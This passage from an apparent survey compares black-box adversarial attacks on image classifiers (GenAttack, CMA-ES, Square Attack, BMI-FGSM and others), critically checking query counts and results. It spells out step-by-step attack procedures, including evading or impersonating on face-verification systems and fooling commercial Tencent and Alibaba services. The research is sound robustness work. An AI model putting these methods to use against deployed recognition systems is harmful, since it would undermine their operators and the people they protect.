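The table shows success rates in percent and the median number of queries among successful attacks. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the other datasets, and each image had a random target label.

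| Target | GenAttack, success | GenAttack, queries | ZOO, success | ZOO, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 100 | 996 | 98 | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 96.5 | 804 | 93.3 | 2,064,798 |
| Inception v3 | 100 | 11,081 | 18 | 2,611,456 |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | 95 | 21,966 | 6 | 3,584,623 |

These figures are the basis for the paper's headline claim that GenAttack needs 2,126, 2,568 and 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on the three datasets. (The last ratio comes to 236 from the table.) The ratios reflect ZOO's inefficiency as much as GenAttack's efficiency. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time and uses two queries for each. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so one complete gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids this by updating only some of the values at each step, but its progress is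 still slow.

ZOO's query count also varies greatly between papers. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) report in *POBA-GA* that ZOO needed only 9,250 queries on MNIST and 4,324 on CIFAR-10, against networks of the same design. Their attacks were untargeted, which must explain part of the gap, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is a factor of several hundred, which suggests that the settings or the way queries were counted also differed.

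The method of Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates the whole gradient from noisy copies of the image, is a fairer comparison. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for it on Inception v3 at the same L∞ budget, and GenAttack needed 25% fewer. Ilyas and colleagues' own median was 11,550, and GenAttack needed only 4% fewer than that. GenAttack was therefore about as efficient as the best gradient estimation of 2018.

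### GenAttack against defences

GenAttack needed roughly twice as many queries against ens4, a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, but its success rate barely fell, to 95%. MI-FGSM examples made on a single Inception v3 surrogate fooled ens4 on only 15.2% of images, even though any wrong label counted as a success. GenAttack searches on the defended model itself, so it does not depend on transfer.

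Alzantot and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the image before classifying it. Such defences can make gradients useless, but GenAttack is a genetic algorithm and uses only the classifier's output scores. When the defence removed three bits of colour depth, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet images with a median of 16,301 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 8%. Against JPEG compression, GenAttack succeeded on 89% with 23,822 queries and ZOO on none.

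Total variance minimisation took many more queries to attack. It drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest, so the same image gets a different score each time. GenAttack averaged the scores from 32 queries for every candidate and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, with a median of about 188,000 queries (5,888 × 32). The JPEG and total-variance tests used an L∞ budget of 0.15, three times the usual one, so they don't show that GenAttack could beat these defences with the smaller changes used in the other tests.

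### Evolution strategies

GenAttack stores images and mixes them, whereas an evolution strategy stores a probability distribution, draws candidates from it and shifts or reshapes it towards the better ones. Three types of evolution strategy are common in attacks.

The (1+1)-ES works like the (1+1) search in the one-pixel tests, with Gaussian noise as the random change. A traditional rule increases the noise when more than a fifth of recent children beat their parents and decreases it when fewer do.

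Natural evolution strategies (NES) move the centre of the distribution along an estimated gradient. With n random directions uᵢ and noise of size σ, the estimate is

g = (1/(nσ)) · Σ F(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ

Directions that raise the fitness F get a large weight, so the average points roughly uphill.

CMA-ES also learns the shape of the distribution. It draws candidates with covariance σ²C and updates the matrix C so that future candidates vary more along directions that have worked. To do this, it keeps a decaying sum of past steps called the evolution path. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, use a simplified form with one variance Cᵢ per value. After each successful step z, they set

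p ← (1 − c) · p + √(c(2 − c)) · z/σ

Cᵢ ← (1 − c′) · Cᵢ + c′ · pᵢ²

with c = 0.01 and c′ = 0.001. The first line has the same form as the momentum update in MI-FGSM, with 1 − c in place of the decay factor μ. The square root keeps the entries of p at a typical size of 1 when successive steps are unrelated. If every step moves a value by 1 in the same direction, its entry climbs towards 14, and if the direction alternates, the entry's size settles at about 0.07.

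MI-FGSM steps in the direction of its sum, whereas CMA-ES squares the entries of its sum, the evolution path. Squaring removes their signs, so a large entry makes the search take longer steps along that axis in either direction.

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared the three algorithms on ImageNet. Each algorithm evolved 32 by 32 pixel noise, which the attack enlarged to cover the image. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent and mean queries over all images, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

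| Target | (1+1)-ES, success | NES, success | CMA-ES, success | (1+1)-ES, queries | NES, queries | CMA-ES, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 2,006 | 829 | 156 |
| Inception v3 | 69.5 | 86.9 | 98.9 | 3,127 | 1,766 | 451 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7 | 89.8 | 99.9 | 2,994 | 1,496 | 294 |

CMA-ES did best on every network. The order changes if the averages leave out failed attacks. On ResNet-50, the single-candidate (1+1)-ES then averaged 89 queries, CMA-ES 281 and NES 533. The (1+1)-ES has a low average because, as in the one-pixel tests, it succeeds mainly on easy images.

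CMA-ES drew 25 candidates per generation, and its median was 21 queries on ResNet-50 and 3 on VGG-16. At least half of these images were therefore misclassified in the first generation, when the candidates were still random noise. The algorithms differed more clearly at a smaller perturbation budget of 0.01, where the success rates on ResNet-50 were 22.1% for the (1+1)-ES, 35.7% for NES and 83.5% for CMA-ES, whose median rose to 1,276 queries. The gap was wider still in targeted attacks, where CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images and the other two on about 5%.

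Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES performed best because it used a population larger than one, but they note that this needs further study. Their design can't isolate the effect of population size, because CMA-ES also adapts the shape of its distribution, which the other two methods do not. NES ran with a population of one, although its gradient estimates usually average dozens of samples, so these results probably understate how well it can perform.

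### An evolutionary attack that sees only labels

In the face-recognition paper, Dong and colleagues attacked systems that return only a decision. A verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, while an identification system picks a person from a gallery. The attacker wants either to avoid recognition (dodging) or to pass as a particular person (impersonation).

Like the boundary attack of Brendel and colleagues, the search starts from an image that already fools the system and moves it closer to the original photograph. The starting image is random noise for dodging and a photograph of the other person for impersonation. Each step of this modified (1+1) version of CMA-ES works as follows:

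1. The attacker draws random noise on a grid of 45 by 45 pixels, using the learnt variances.
2. The attacker keeps the noise in a twentieth of the values, favouring those with high variance, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The attacker enlarges the noise to 112 by 112 pixels, adds it to the current image and moves the result slightly towards the original photograph.
4. If the new image still fools the system and is closer to the original, it replaces the current one, and the attacker updates the path and the variances.

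The pull towards the original in step 3 is essential. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the line back to the original, so it almost never brings the image closer. Dong and colleagues prove that without the pull, the chance of an improvement is at most proportional to 1/n² for an image with n values. With their noise scale and equal variances, the bound is one candidate in 35,000 for a full-size face. The attacker adjusts the strength of the pull so that about a fifth of candidates succeed.

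An attack of this kind has no fixed budget and no ordinary success rate, because every image it keeps fools the system. The paper instead reports the mean squared change to the image after a given number of queries. For dodging in face verification on ArcFace, a leading recognition model, the evolutionary attack reached a root-mean-square change of about 3.1 on the 0–255 scale after 5,000 queries. The boundary attack was at about 32, and a method that estimates gradients from distances to the boundary was at about 19. After 100,000 queries, the evolutionary attack reached 1.0 and the boundary attack 1.2. Evolution made the search much faster, but an attacker who can make that many queries would gain little from it.

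Most of the speed came from the smaller grid. On ArcFace with 10,000 queries, learning the variances reduced the mean squared change by about 10%, from 4.2 to 3.8 (in units of 10⁻⁴). Changing only some of the values lowered it to 2.6 when they were chosen by variance and 3.0 when they were chosen at random. The complete attack, with the 45-by-45 grid, reached 0.52. The evolution path, the part that resembles momentum, therefore helped only modestly. A 15-by-15 grid was too coarse and left relatively large changes.

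Dong and colleagues also attacked Tencent's commercial face-verification service, using ten pairs of photographs and up to 10,000 queries per pair. The service returns a similarity score, but the team used only whether it exceeded 90. Their attack needed an average change of about 13 on the 0–255 scale to impersonate someone, compared with about 33 for the boundary attack. The same attack needed a change of only 1.6 on ArcFace, so results on research models may understate how hard a commercial system is to fool.

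### Attacks that limit pixels or shrink the change

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) introduced a simple evolution strategy for attacks under an L0 limit. In each generation, it picks a random pixel, tries several random colours there (15 for ImageNet), and keeps the one that lowers the true label's probability most. It fooled ResNet-50 on all 50 test images, with a mean of 1,242 queries and a median of 729. It altered about 82 pixels per image, which the paper reports as an L0 distance of 247 because it counts the three colour channels separately.

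On CIFAR-10, EvoBA succeeded on every image with a mean of 179 queries and about six altered pixels. A purely random attack, which repeatedly recolours a batch of pixels in the original image, succeeded on 69.5% of them. The random attack had the higher success rate with fewer than about 112 queries because it changed many pixels at once. EvoBA's main advantages were its higher success on harder images and its smaller changes.

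In POBA-GA, the genetic algorithm of Chen and colleagues, fitness depends only on the network's output probabilities until the attack succeeds. After that, the fitness function also penalises the size of the change, and the search continues for smaller perturbations. On ResNet-50, POBA-GA succeeded on 98% of images. It averaged 492 queries to the first success and 3,614 by the end, and either figure could be reported as the number of queries needed. Making the change smaller used over six times as many queries as fooling the network.

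Chen and colleagues also built a version for targets that return only labels. It estimates a candidate's probabilities by querying 100 noisy copies and counting the labels. On VGG-19, the success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the reported number of queries to first success rose from 536 to 6,276. The 6,276 figure is doubtful because, at 100 queries per candidate, it would cover only 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50, and the paper's text gives the increase as about a hundredfold.

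### Square Attack as a yardstick

An evolutionary attack should at least beat a good random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, provide a strong one. It keeps a single image and uses no gradient, crossover or learnt distribution. For an L∞ budget:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel by either +ε or −ε.
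2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each channel to +ε or −ε throughout the square.
3. If the true label's lead over the next label shrinks, the attacker keeps the square, and otherwise discards it.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at about 50 pixels on a side in an image of 224 by 224.

Squares are used because convolutional filters are usually square, and a change affects a filter's output most if it fills the filter's whole field of view. A 3-by-3 filter fits into a square of 36 pixels in 16 positions, into a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14 and into a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10, but it hardly ever fits into 36 scattered pixels.

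Tests on ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05 support this. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took a mean of 401 queries. Giving each colour channel a single sign reduced this to 339, and grouping the pixels into squares as well reduced it to 73. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 to 11. Every version succeeded on every image, so the differences don't come from leaving out hard cases.

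Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared their random search with two attacks by Meunier, Atif and Teytaud that use forms of CMA-ES to choose the values of square tiles on a fixed grid. The random search needed 2 to 7 times fewer queries on average across three ImageNet networks, and it failed no more often on any of them. On Inception v3, one of the evolutionary attacks had a slightly lower median, with 20 queries compared with 24 for the random search.

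Square Attack is also useful for testing defences that hide gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an L2 budget of 2, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

### Does a population earn its cost?

Evaluating each member of a population takes a query, so a population has to find better changes than a single candidate would with the same number of queries. The closest thing to a controlled test of this is QuEry Attack, which Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) describe in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. It uses the stripes from Square Attack as the starting population and the squares as mutations, and adds a population of 70, crossover and selection.

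With an L∞ budget of 6/255 on 200 ImageNet images, QuEry and Square Attack needed similar numbers of queries. QuEry's median was 276 on Inception v3, 211 on ResNet-50 and 77 on VGG-16, while Square Attack's was 263, 248 and 86. Both succeeded on at least 99% of images. At larger budgets QuEry had lower medians, between 1 and 22 queries. A median below 70 means that the first generation already contained a successful adversarial example for most images, so these low medians are due to the stripes rather than evolution.

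QuEry often had a higher success rate than Square Attack on CIFAR-10, such as 99% against 87% on ResNet-50 at 6/255. However, the Square Attack baseline may be unreliable, because its success rate on the CIFAR-10 Inception v3 fell from 95.5% to 89.5% as the perturbation budget grew from 6/255 to 24/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a working attack should not get noticeably worse. Something in the settings or the software probably reduced its success rate.

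The other evidence also suggests that choosing good changes to the image matters more than keeping a population. Like the (1+1)-ES, Square Attack alters one image and keeps the better version. On ResNet-50, with the same L∞ budget and query limit, the (1+1)-ES succeeded on 70.7% of images and Square Attack on 100%. The image samples differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In tests by Alzantot and colleagues, larger populations took fewer generations but more queries, which is why GenAttack keeps only six candidates.

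A population may help more when the task is harder. CMA-ES improved most on the single-candidate search when budgets were small and the attack had to produce a chosen label, although its learnt distribution may explain the gain. A population also saves time if the target can process many images at once. In tests by Ilie and colleagues, EvoBA took 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while SimBA, a sequential attack, took 26 seconds. The two attacks used a similar number of queries, so an attacker who pays per query would not save money by using EvoBA.

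QuEry Attack also worked against defended models, though it needed more queries. At 6/255, it fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet network on 93.5% of images with a median of 1,187 queries.

### Searching a generative model

In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) evolved the input to an image generator instead of the pixels. Their generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a list of random numbers and a class label into a picture of that class. They evolved lists of 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10. The more successful of their two fitness functions rewards both a small gap between the classifier's top two labels and a low probability for the class given to the generator.

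The classifier mislabelled 35% of all the MNIST images and 75% of all the CIFAR-10 images that the search generated. These aren't success rates in the usual sense, because there is no original image and no limit on the change. A generated aeroplane that looks like a bird would also count as a success. The paper says people could classify all the images correctly, but there were millions of them, so nobody can have checked each one.

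The study does offer some support for populations. With the same number of evaluations, evolution produced 28% more misclassified images on MNIST than a local search that kept one candidate and restarted when stuck, and 36% more on CIFAR-10. These counts don't show how soon each search found its first misclassified image. Once evolution finds a successful list, small variations on it can add many similar images to the total.

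### Which query counts can be compared?

The table brings together results from the different papers. Query counts are for successful attacks unless the row says otherwise.

| Attack | Target | Distance and budget | Goal | Success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | L∞, 0.05 | Targeted | 100 | Median 11,081 |
| CMA-ES | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | Untargeted | 99.9 | Mean 281 |
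| CMA-ES on tiles | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | Untargeted | 100 | Mean 270 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | L∞, 0.05 | Untargeted | 100 | Mean 73 |
| QuEry Attack | ResNet-50 | L∞, 6/255 (0.024) | Untargeted | 100 | Median 211 |
| Square Attack, rerun | ResNet-50 | L∞, 6/255 (0.024) | Untargeted | 99 | Median 248 |
| EvoBA | ResNet-50 | L0, 1,000 values | Untargeted | 100 | Mean 1,242 |
| POBA-GA | ResNet-50 | L2, no fixed budget | Untargeted | 98 | Mean 492 to first success, 3,614 in all |
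| Label-only evolutionary attack | ArcFace | L2, as small as possible | Dodging | – | 10,000, fixed in advance |
| GAN search | CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 | None | Any wrong label | 75 of generated images | – |

QuEry Attack is best compared with the rerun of Square Attack, because both used the same images, network and budget. The three attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05 are also close enough to compare, since all had a limit of 10,000 queries, but small differences in their results could come from the choice of images.

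GenAttack may not be less efficient than these attacks, even though it used 11,081 queries, because it had to make the model output one particular label out of a thousand. The other counts are also hard to compare. EvoBA could change only a few pixels, and POBA-GA's count depends on when the attacker decides that the change is small enough. The label-only attack ran for a preset number of queries, and its result was the size of the change.

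## What happens when momentum and evolutionary search are combined?

The two families can be combined in two ways. An attacker without a surrogate model can take MI-FGSM's small signed steps and use an evolutionary search to estimate the signs that a surrogate's gradient would have supplied. The black-box momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (BMI-FGSM) does this. It fools ImageNet models but probably needs tens of thousands of queries per image. An attacker with a surrogate can use it to give a query search a better starting image or better directions to try. This can cut the number of queries by more than half if the surrogate resembles the target.

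### How BMI-FGSM guesses gradient signs

MI-FGSM uses only the sign of its accumulated gradient to move the image, so an attacker who can guess the signs doesn't need the gradient itself. In *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) search for these signs with DE. Each of the 100 candidates in the population is a grid of +1s and −1s, with one entry for every pixel value.

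They set DE's scaling factor to 1 and take the sign of the result:

child = sign(a + (b − c))

Where b and c agree, their difference is zero and the child copies a. Where they disagree, the difference is +2 or −2, which outweighs a, and the child copies b. For example, if a = (+1, −1, −1, +1), b = (+1, +1, +1, −1) and c = (+1, +1, −1, +1), the child is (+1, −1, +1, −1). Crossover then replaces about a tenth of the child's entries with the parent's. Because every entry is a copy, DE can't reverse a sign that the whole population shares, so the attack needs a supply of new random grids.

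To measure a grid's fitness, the attacker adds it to the image and queries the target. The fitness is the probability of the true label minus the highest probability of any other label, and lower is better. One round of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker adds each grid to the current image at a trial distance α and records its fitness.
2. DE evolves the grids for 100 generations, always testing them on the same image at the same distance.
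3. The attacker adds each surviving grid to the image at a smaller distance β, and the fittest result becomes the new current image.
4. The best 20 grids go into the next round, along with 80 new random ones.

The permanent step β is ε/T, as in MI-FGSM, where T is the number of rounds. The trial distance α starts at ε and shrinks by β after each round. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.2 and 20 rounds, the attack tests grids at a distance of 0.2 in the first round and then moves the image by 0.01. In the second round, it tests them at 0.19. Lin and colleagues introduced this "double step size" because the search tended to get stuck in local optima when it tested grids only at the small distance.

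Carrying over the best grids replaces MI-FGSM's running sum. Lin and colleagues chose not to sum the guessed signs directly because the errors would add up too, and because a sum of gradients doesn't suit candidates that can only be +1 or −1.

### Which parts of the attack matter?

On ImageNet, the attacked model was VGG-16, and an untargeted attack succeeded only if it pushed the true label out of the model's top five predictions. BMI-FGSM succeeded on 98.6% of images, the same rate as white-box MI-FGSM and the black-box attack ZOO. In targeted attacks, it succeeded on 93.2%, compared with 21.6% for ZOO. In the untargeted test, BMI-FGSM took 7.4 minutes per image and ZOO took 18.1, while MI-FGSM, which could compute the gradient directly, took less than six seconds.

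Lin and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the attack. The change and first success in the table are averages.

| Version | Success (%) | Change (L∞) | First success (iteration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete BMI-FGSM | 98.6 | 0.025 | 861 |
| Only one step size | 70.3 | 0.021 | 808 |
| Images as candidates instead of signs | 63.5 | 0.020 | 797 |
| No reuse of candidates | 0 | – | – |

The weaker versions seem slightly faster and less visible, probably because they succeeded only on easier images. In a longer demonstration with 2,000 iterations, the complete attack cut the probability of the true label to 0.05. That probability stayed at about 0.55 with one step size and about 0.99 without reuse.

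The attack's total failure without reuse shows that it can't start each round from scratch, since 100 generations are too few to turn random signs for about 150,000 values into a useful direction. This failure is weaker evidence that reuse works like momentum. I-FGSM has no momentum and still fooled its surrogate on every image in the tests by Dong and colleagues, because it gets an accurate gradient at every step. Momentum mainly improves transfer in MI-FGSM, whereas BMI-FGSM needs the carried-over grids to find a usable direction at all. Those grids also have to compete again on the new image, while MI-FGSM adds old gradients to its sum whether or not they still help.

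### The cost in queries

Lin and colleagues report running times but not query counts for these tests. With 20 rounds of 100 generations and 100 candidates per generation, the attack can use 200,000 queries. Testing the starting grids and the permanent steps adds another 4,000.

If an iteration is a generation, a first success at iteration 861 means about 86,000 queries. It can hardly mean 861 queries, because the attack first changes the image only after about 10,000. The average change of 0.025 allows only a rough check, because the budget is uncertain: Lin and colleagues say only that they adapted the CIFAR-10 settings for ImageNet. If the budget was 0.05, each step was 0.0025, and a change of 0.025 took ten steps, or about 1,000 generations, which is close to 861. If they kept the budget of 0.2, the same change took two or three steps, or about 200 to 300 generations (20,000 to 30,000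 queries).

Either figure is high for an untargeted attack. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, and according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks now need only dozens of queries. Those attacks usually have to change only the top label, which is easier than pushing the true label out of the top five, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

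### The test on a commercial service

Lin and colleagues also attacked Alibaba's Aliyun Image Recognition service, which returns scores for at most five labels. With a limit of 5,000 queries per image and ε = 0.1, BMI-FGSM changed the top label of 23 of 25 images (92%). The service offered 5,000 free queries and then charged about $1.50 for every 5,000, so 86,000 queries would have cost about $26.

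This result shows that the attack can work on a commercial system, but the task was much easier than the ImageNet test. The budget of 0.1 is about 26 on the 0–255 scale, while transfer experiments usually allow 16, and any change of the top label counted as a success. The test included no comparison with random noise or a simpler search, so some of the labels may have been easy to change.

The query limit may also have kept the test from covering the whole method. With 100 candidates, 5,000 queries cover only 50 generations, half of the first round. Unless Lin and colleagues used a smaller population or shorter rounds, the attack must have succeeded during that round, with trial images at the full distance of 0.1 and before it could reuse any candidates. In that case, the test supports DE's search for signs but not the part of the method that stands in for momentum.

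### Do the examples transfer?

Lin and colleagues tested whether the adversarial examples from BMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM fooled models other than the one they were built on. The table gives the average L∞ change and the range of transfer rates across two or three other models, in percent.

| Test | MI-FGSM, change | BMI-FGSM, change | MI-FGSM, transfer | BMI-FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 0.195 | 0.227 | 20.0–30.0 | 36.0–38.0 |
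| MNIST, targeted | 0.247 | 0.314 | 42.2–45.4 | 24.0–39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.020 | 0.034 | 19.4–31.6 | 14.5–21.5 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.035 | 0.047 | 38.3–55.2 | 20.1–25.4 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.003 | 0.025 | 11.0–12.3 | 28.8–30.1 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 0.005 | 0.046 | 9.6–11.0 | 29.0–33.3 |

BMI-FGSM appears much better than MI-FGSM on ImageNet, but its changes were eight to nine times as large. Lin and colleagues let MI-FGSM stop as soon as it fooled the original model, and its average change of 0.003 is smaller than the gap between adjacent 8-bit pixel values. If each step was 0.0025, as a budget of 0.05 over 20 steps implies, most of the untargeted attacks stopped after one step. Momentum has no effect on the first step because there are no earlier gradients to add. The ImageNet results are therefore almost no evidence of how well MI-FGSM transfers when it uses its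 whole budget.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative. MI-FGSM transferred better to all three models in both the untargeted and targeted tests, even though its changes were smaller. Its advantage was largest in targeted attacks, where it fooled VGG-16 on 55.2% of images, compared with 20.1% for BMI-FGSM. On MNIST, BMI-FGSM did better in the untargeted test, with changes about 16% larger, but worse in the targeted one. Signs from a real gradient thus seem to transfer at least as well as evolved ones when the changes are similar in size, though nobody has tested the two at exactly the same size.

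Lin and colleagues' ImageNet results only partly support their claim that BMI-FGSM's examples are more transferable than ZOO's. In the untargeted test, ZOO's examples fooled each of the two other models 37.0% of the time, compared with 28.8% and 30.1% for BMI-FGSM. BMI-FGSM was slightly ahead in the targeted test, with 29.0% and 33.3% against 25.0% and 31.3%.

Those targeted figures are based on very few images. The success rates on VGG-16 are all consistent with a sample of 74, which suggests that the model misclassified 26 of the original 100 images and that Lin and colleagues left them out. ZOO's targeted success rate of 21.6% would then be 16 images, of which four also fooled one of the two other models and five fooled the other. One image more or fewer would change ZOO's transfer rate by about six points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, BMI-FGSM transferred better than ZOO in every test.

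### A challenge from simpler evolutionary attacks

If DE has to find a direction anyway, the gradient-style steps may be unnecessary. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) compares BMI-FGSM with two attacks that evolve a short list of pixel changes, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO. Both attacks make a child by adding pixels to the list, deleting one, or altering the listed colours with the DE formula, each with a probability of one third. Pixel-SOO first tries to close the gap between the top two labels, then raises the probability of the new label once the label has changed. Pixel-MOO also tries to keep the list short, and prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals.

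Bartlett and colleagues ran each attack ten times on 50 ImageNet images, with VGG-16 as the target. BMI-FGSM succeeded in at least one run on 11 images, while Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO did so on all 50. On average, Pixel-SOO changed 67 of an image's 50,176 pixels and Pixel-MOO changed 54. Pixel-SOO succeeded in every run, but Pixel-MOO failed in some runs on about a fifth of the images.

The result provides little evidence about BMI-FGSM at full strength, because every attack was limited to a population of 20 and 400 generations. That limit of 8,000 evaluations is 4% of what Lin and colleagues' settings allow and less than a tenth of the 86,000 at which BMI-FGSM seems to have first succeeded. An attacker with only 8,000 queries has good reason to prefer Pixel-SOO, which averaged 32 generations, or about 640 evaluations. On the 11 images where both attacks succeeded, Pixel-SOO averaged about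 16 generations and BMI-FGSM about 184.

There were also signs that the BMI-FGSM code wasn't working properly:

- It labelled the unaltered picture of a grey fox a garbage truck, which Bartlett and colleagues suspect was due to its preprocessing. They counted the later change to "Model T" as a success, although the first label was already wrong.
- It failed to load another image.
- One success came at generation 0, before any evolution.
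- BMI-FGSM moves every pixel value at every step, but the recorded changes never covered more than 15,992 pixels. Rounding or a fault in the counting may have hidden the rest.

The running times are even less comparable. BMI-FGSM averaged 1,857 seconds and Pixel-SOO averaged 176, but BMI-FGSM ran on a CPU and the pixel attacks ran on GPUs. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that using a CPU probably slowed BMI-FGSM down.

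The two kinds of attack would be hard to rank even with working code and equal budgets, because the pixel attacks change a few pixels by large amounts and BMI-FGSM changes all of them by small amounts. Counting altered pixels favours L0 attacks, and measuring the largest change would favour BMI-FGSM. Pixel-SOO's success also can't be credited to DE alone, since about two thirds of its children come from adding or deleting pixels.

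Their follow-up study, *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024), compared five versions of the pixel search on 150 images and five networks, with up to 600 generations. The version with a single goal was the fastest and most successful, and a version of Pixel-MOO altered the fewest pixels. They didn't run BMI-FGSM again, so the evidence against it still comes from the 2023 experiment.

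The follow-up also added a clean-up step, which moves the altered pixels back towards their original colours as long as the label stays wrong. On a picture of a Welsh springer spaniel, this cut the number of altered pixels from 16 to 2 for the Pixel-MOO version and from 6,098 to 3 for another, so much of what the search had changed in that image was unnecessary. Bartlett and colleagues describe the first reduction as 40% in pixels and 42.86% in colour, but the values in their table give about 88% for both. Each clean-up attempt needs another query, so making the changes less visible takes more queries.

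### Starting from a transferred example

An attacker with a surrogate model can use it to choose the initial perturbation signs instead of evolving them from noise. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) build an adversarial example on several local models and send it to the target. If it works, the attack has used one query. If it fails, a query-based search starts from that image instead of the original, with the L∞ limit still centred on the original.

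The tests used NES and AutoZOOM, a faster variant of ZOO that estimates gradients along random directions. Attacks on undefended models had to produce the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, while attacks on defended models only had to produce any wrong label. The table gives the percentage of local examples that worked immediately and the mean number of queries per successful attack.

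| Target | Search | Direct transfer (%) | Queries, original start | Queries, transferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | AutoZOOM | 62.8 | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 network | AutoZOOM | 63.6 | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 network | NES | 63.6 | 1,091 | 340 |
| ImageNet DenseNet | AutoZOOM | 3.4 | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet DenseNet | NES | 3.4 | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 10.1 | 2,632 | 2,532 |
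| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | NES | 10.1 | 7,371 | 7,317 |

Much of the saving on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from examples that transferred at once. But failed examples were useful too. Leaving out the immediate successes, AutoZOOM's average on MNIST fell from 3,248 queries to 770. On ImageNet, where hardly any targeted examples transferred, almost the whole saving of 23% to 32% came from better starting points. (The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which can't be right because the averages are higher.)

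The method barely helped against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model when the surrogates were ordinarily trained. When Suya and colleagues replaced them with two adversarially trained surrogates, direct transfer rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the query saving rose to 20.5% for AutoZOOM and 32.1% for NES. Those surrogates were worse against an ordinarily trained target, where AutoZOOM's saving fell from 77.1% to 35.7%. None of the 31 combinations of surrogates transferred well to both kinds of target, so the attacker has to know or guess how the developer trained the target.

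Suya and colleagues built their local examples with PGD and left out momentum, although they expected it to be compatible with their attack. Their results therefore don't show how much starting from MI-FGSM examples would help. They also tried retraining the surrogates on the target model's outputs, but this was not generally useful. Attacking the most promising images first helped more, and could save over 70% of the queries for an attacker who wanted any ten adversarial examples from 100 ImageNet images.

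Evolutionary searches can use the same idea. The genetic algorithm in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) starts with examples built on a local model instead of noisy copies of the original. It is designed to mislead both a classifier and the tool that explains the classifier's decisions.

### Using the surrogate's gradient as a guide

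A surrogate can also suggest directions throughout the search. Suya and colleagues found no evidence that this would help, because the gradients of the local and target models were almost at right angles. In the same year, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) showed that even a very weak similarity between gradients can save queries.

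Their starting point was the random gradient-free method (RGF), which, like NES, estimates the target's gradient from queries along q random directions. Cheng and colleagues tilt these directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and λ sets how much the attack relies on the surrogate. The attack ignores the surrogate when λ = 0, and when λ = 1 it uses the surrogate's gradient directly and skips the q queries.

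The best λ depends on the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, which the attacker can estimate with about a dozen queries. With q = 50 and the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image, the formula of Cheng and colleagues sets λ to 1, relying entirely on the surrogate, once the similarity reaches √(99/268,301), or about 0.019 (an angle of 88.9 degrees). Even a surrogate gradient almost perpendicular to the target's can be more accurate than an estimate from queries, because 50 random directions in so large a space produce an estimate with a similarity of only about 0.014.

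Cheng and colleagues tested the method, called P-RGF, in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The L2 budget allowed a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack. In the last two columns, the attack draws its random directions on a 50-by-50-pixel grid and enlarges them to cover the image.

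| Target | RGF | P-RGF | RGF, coarse grid | P-RGF, coarse grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

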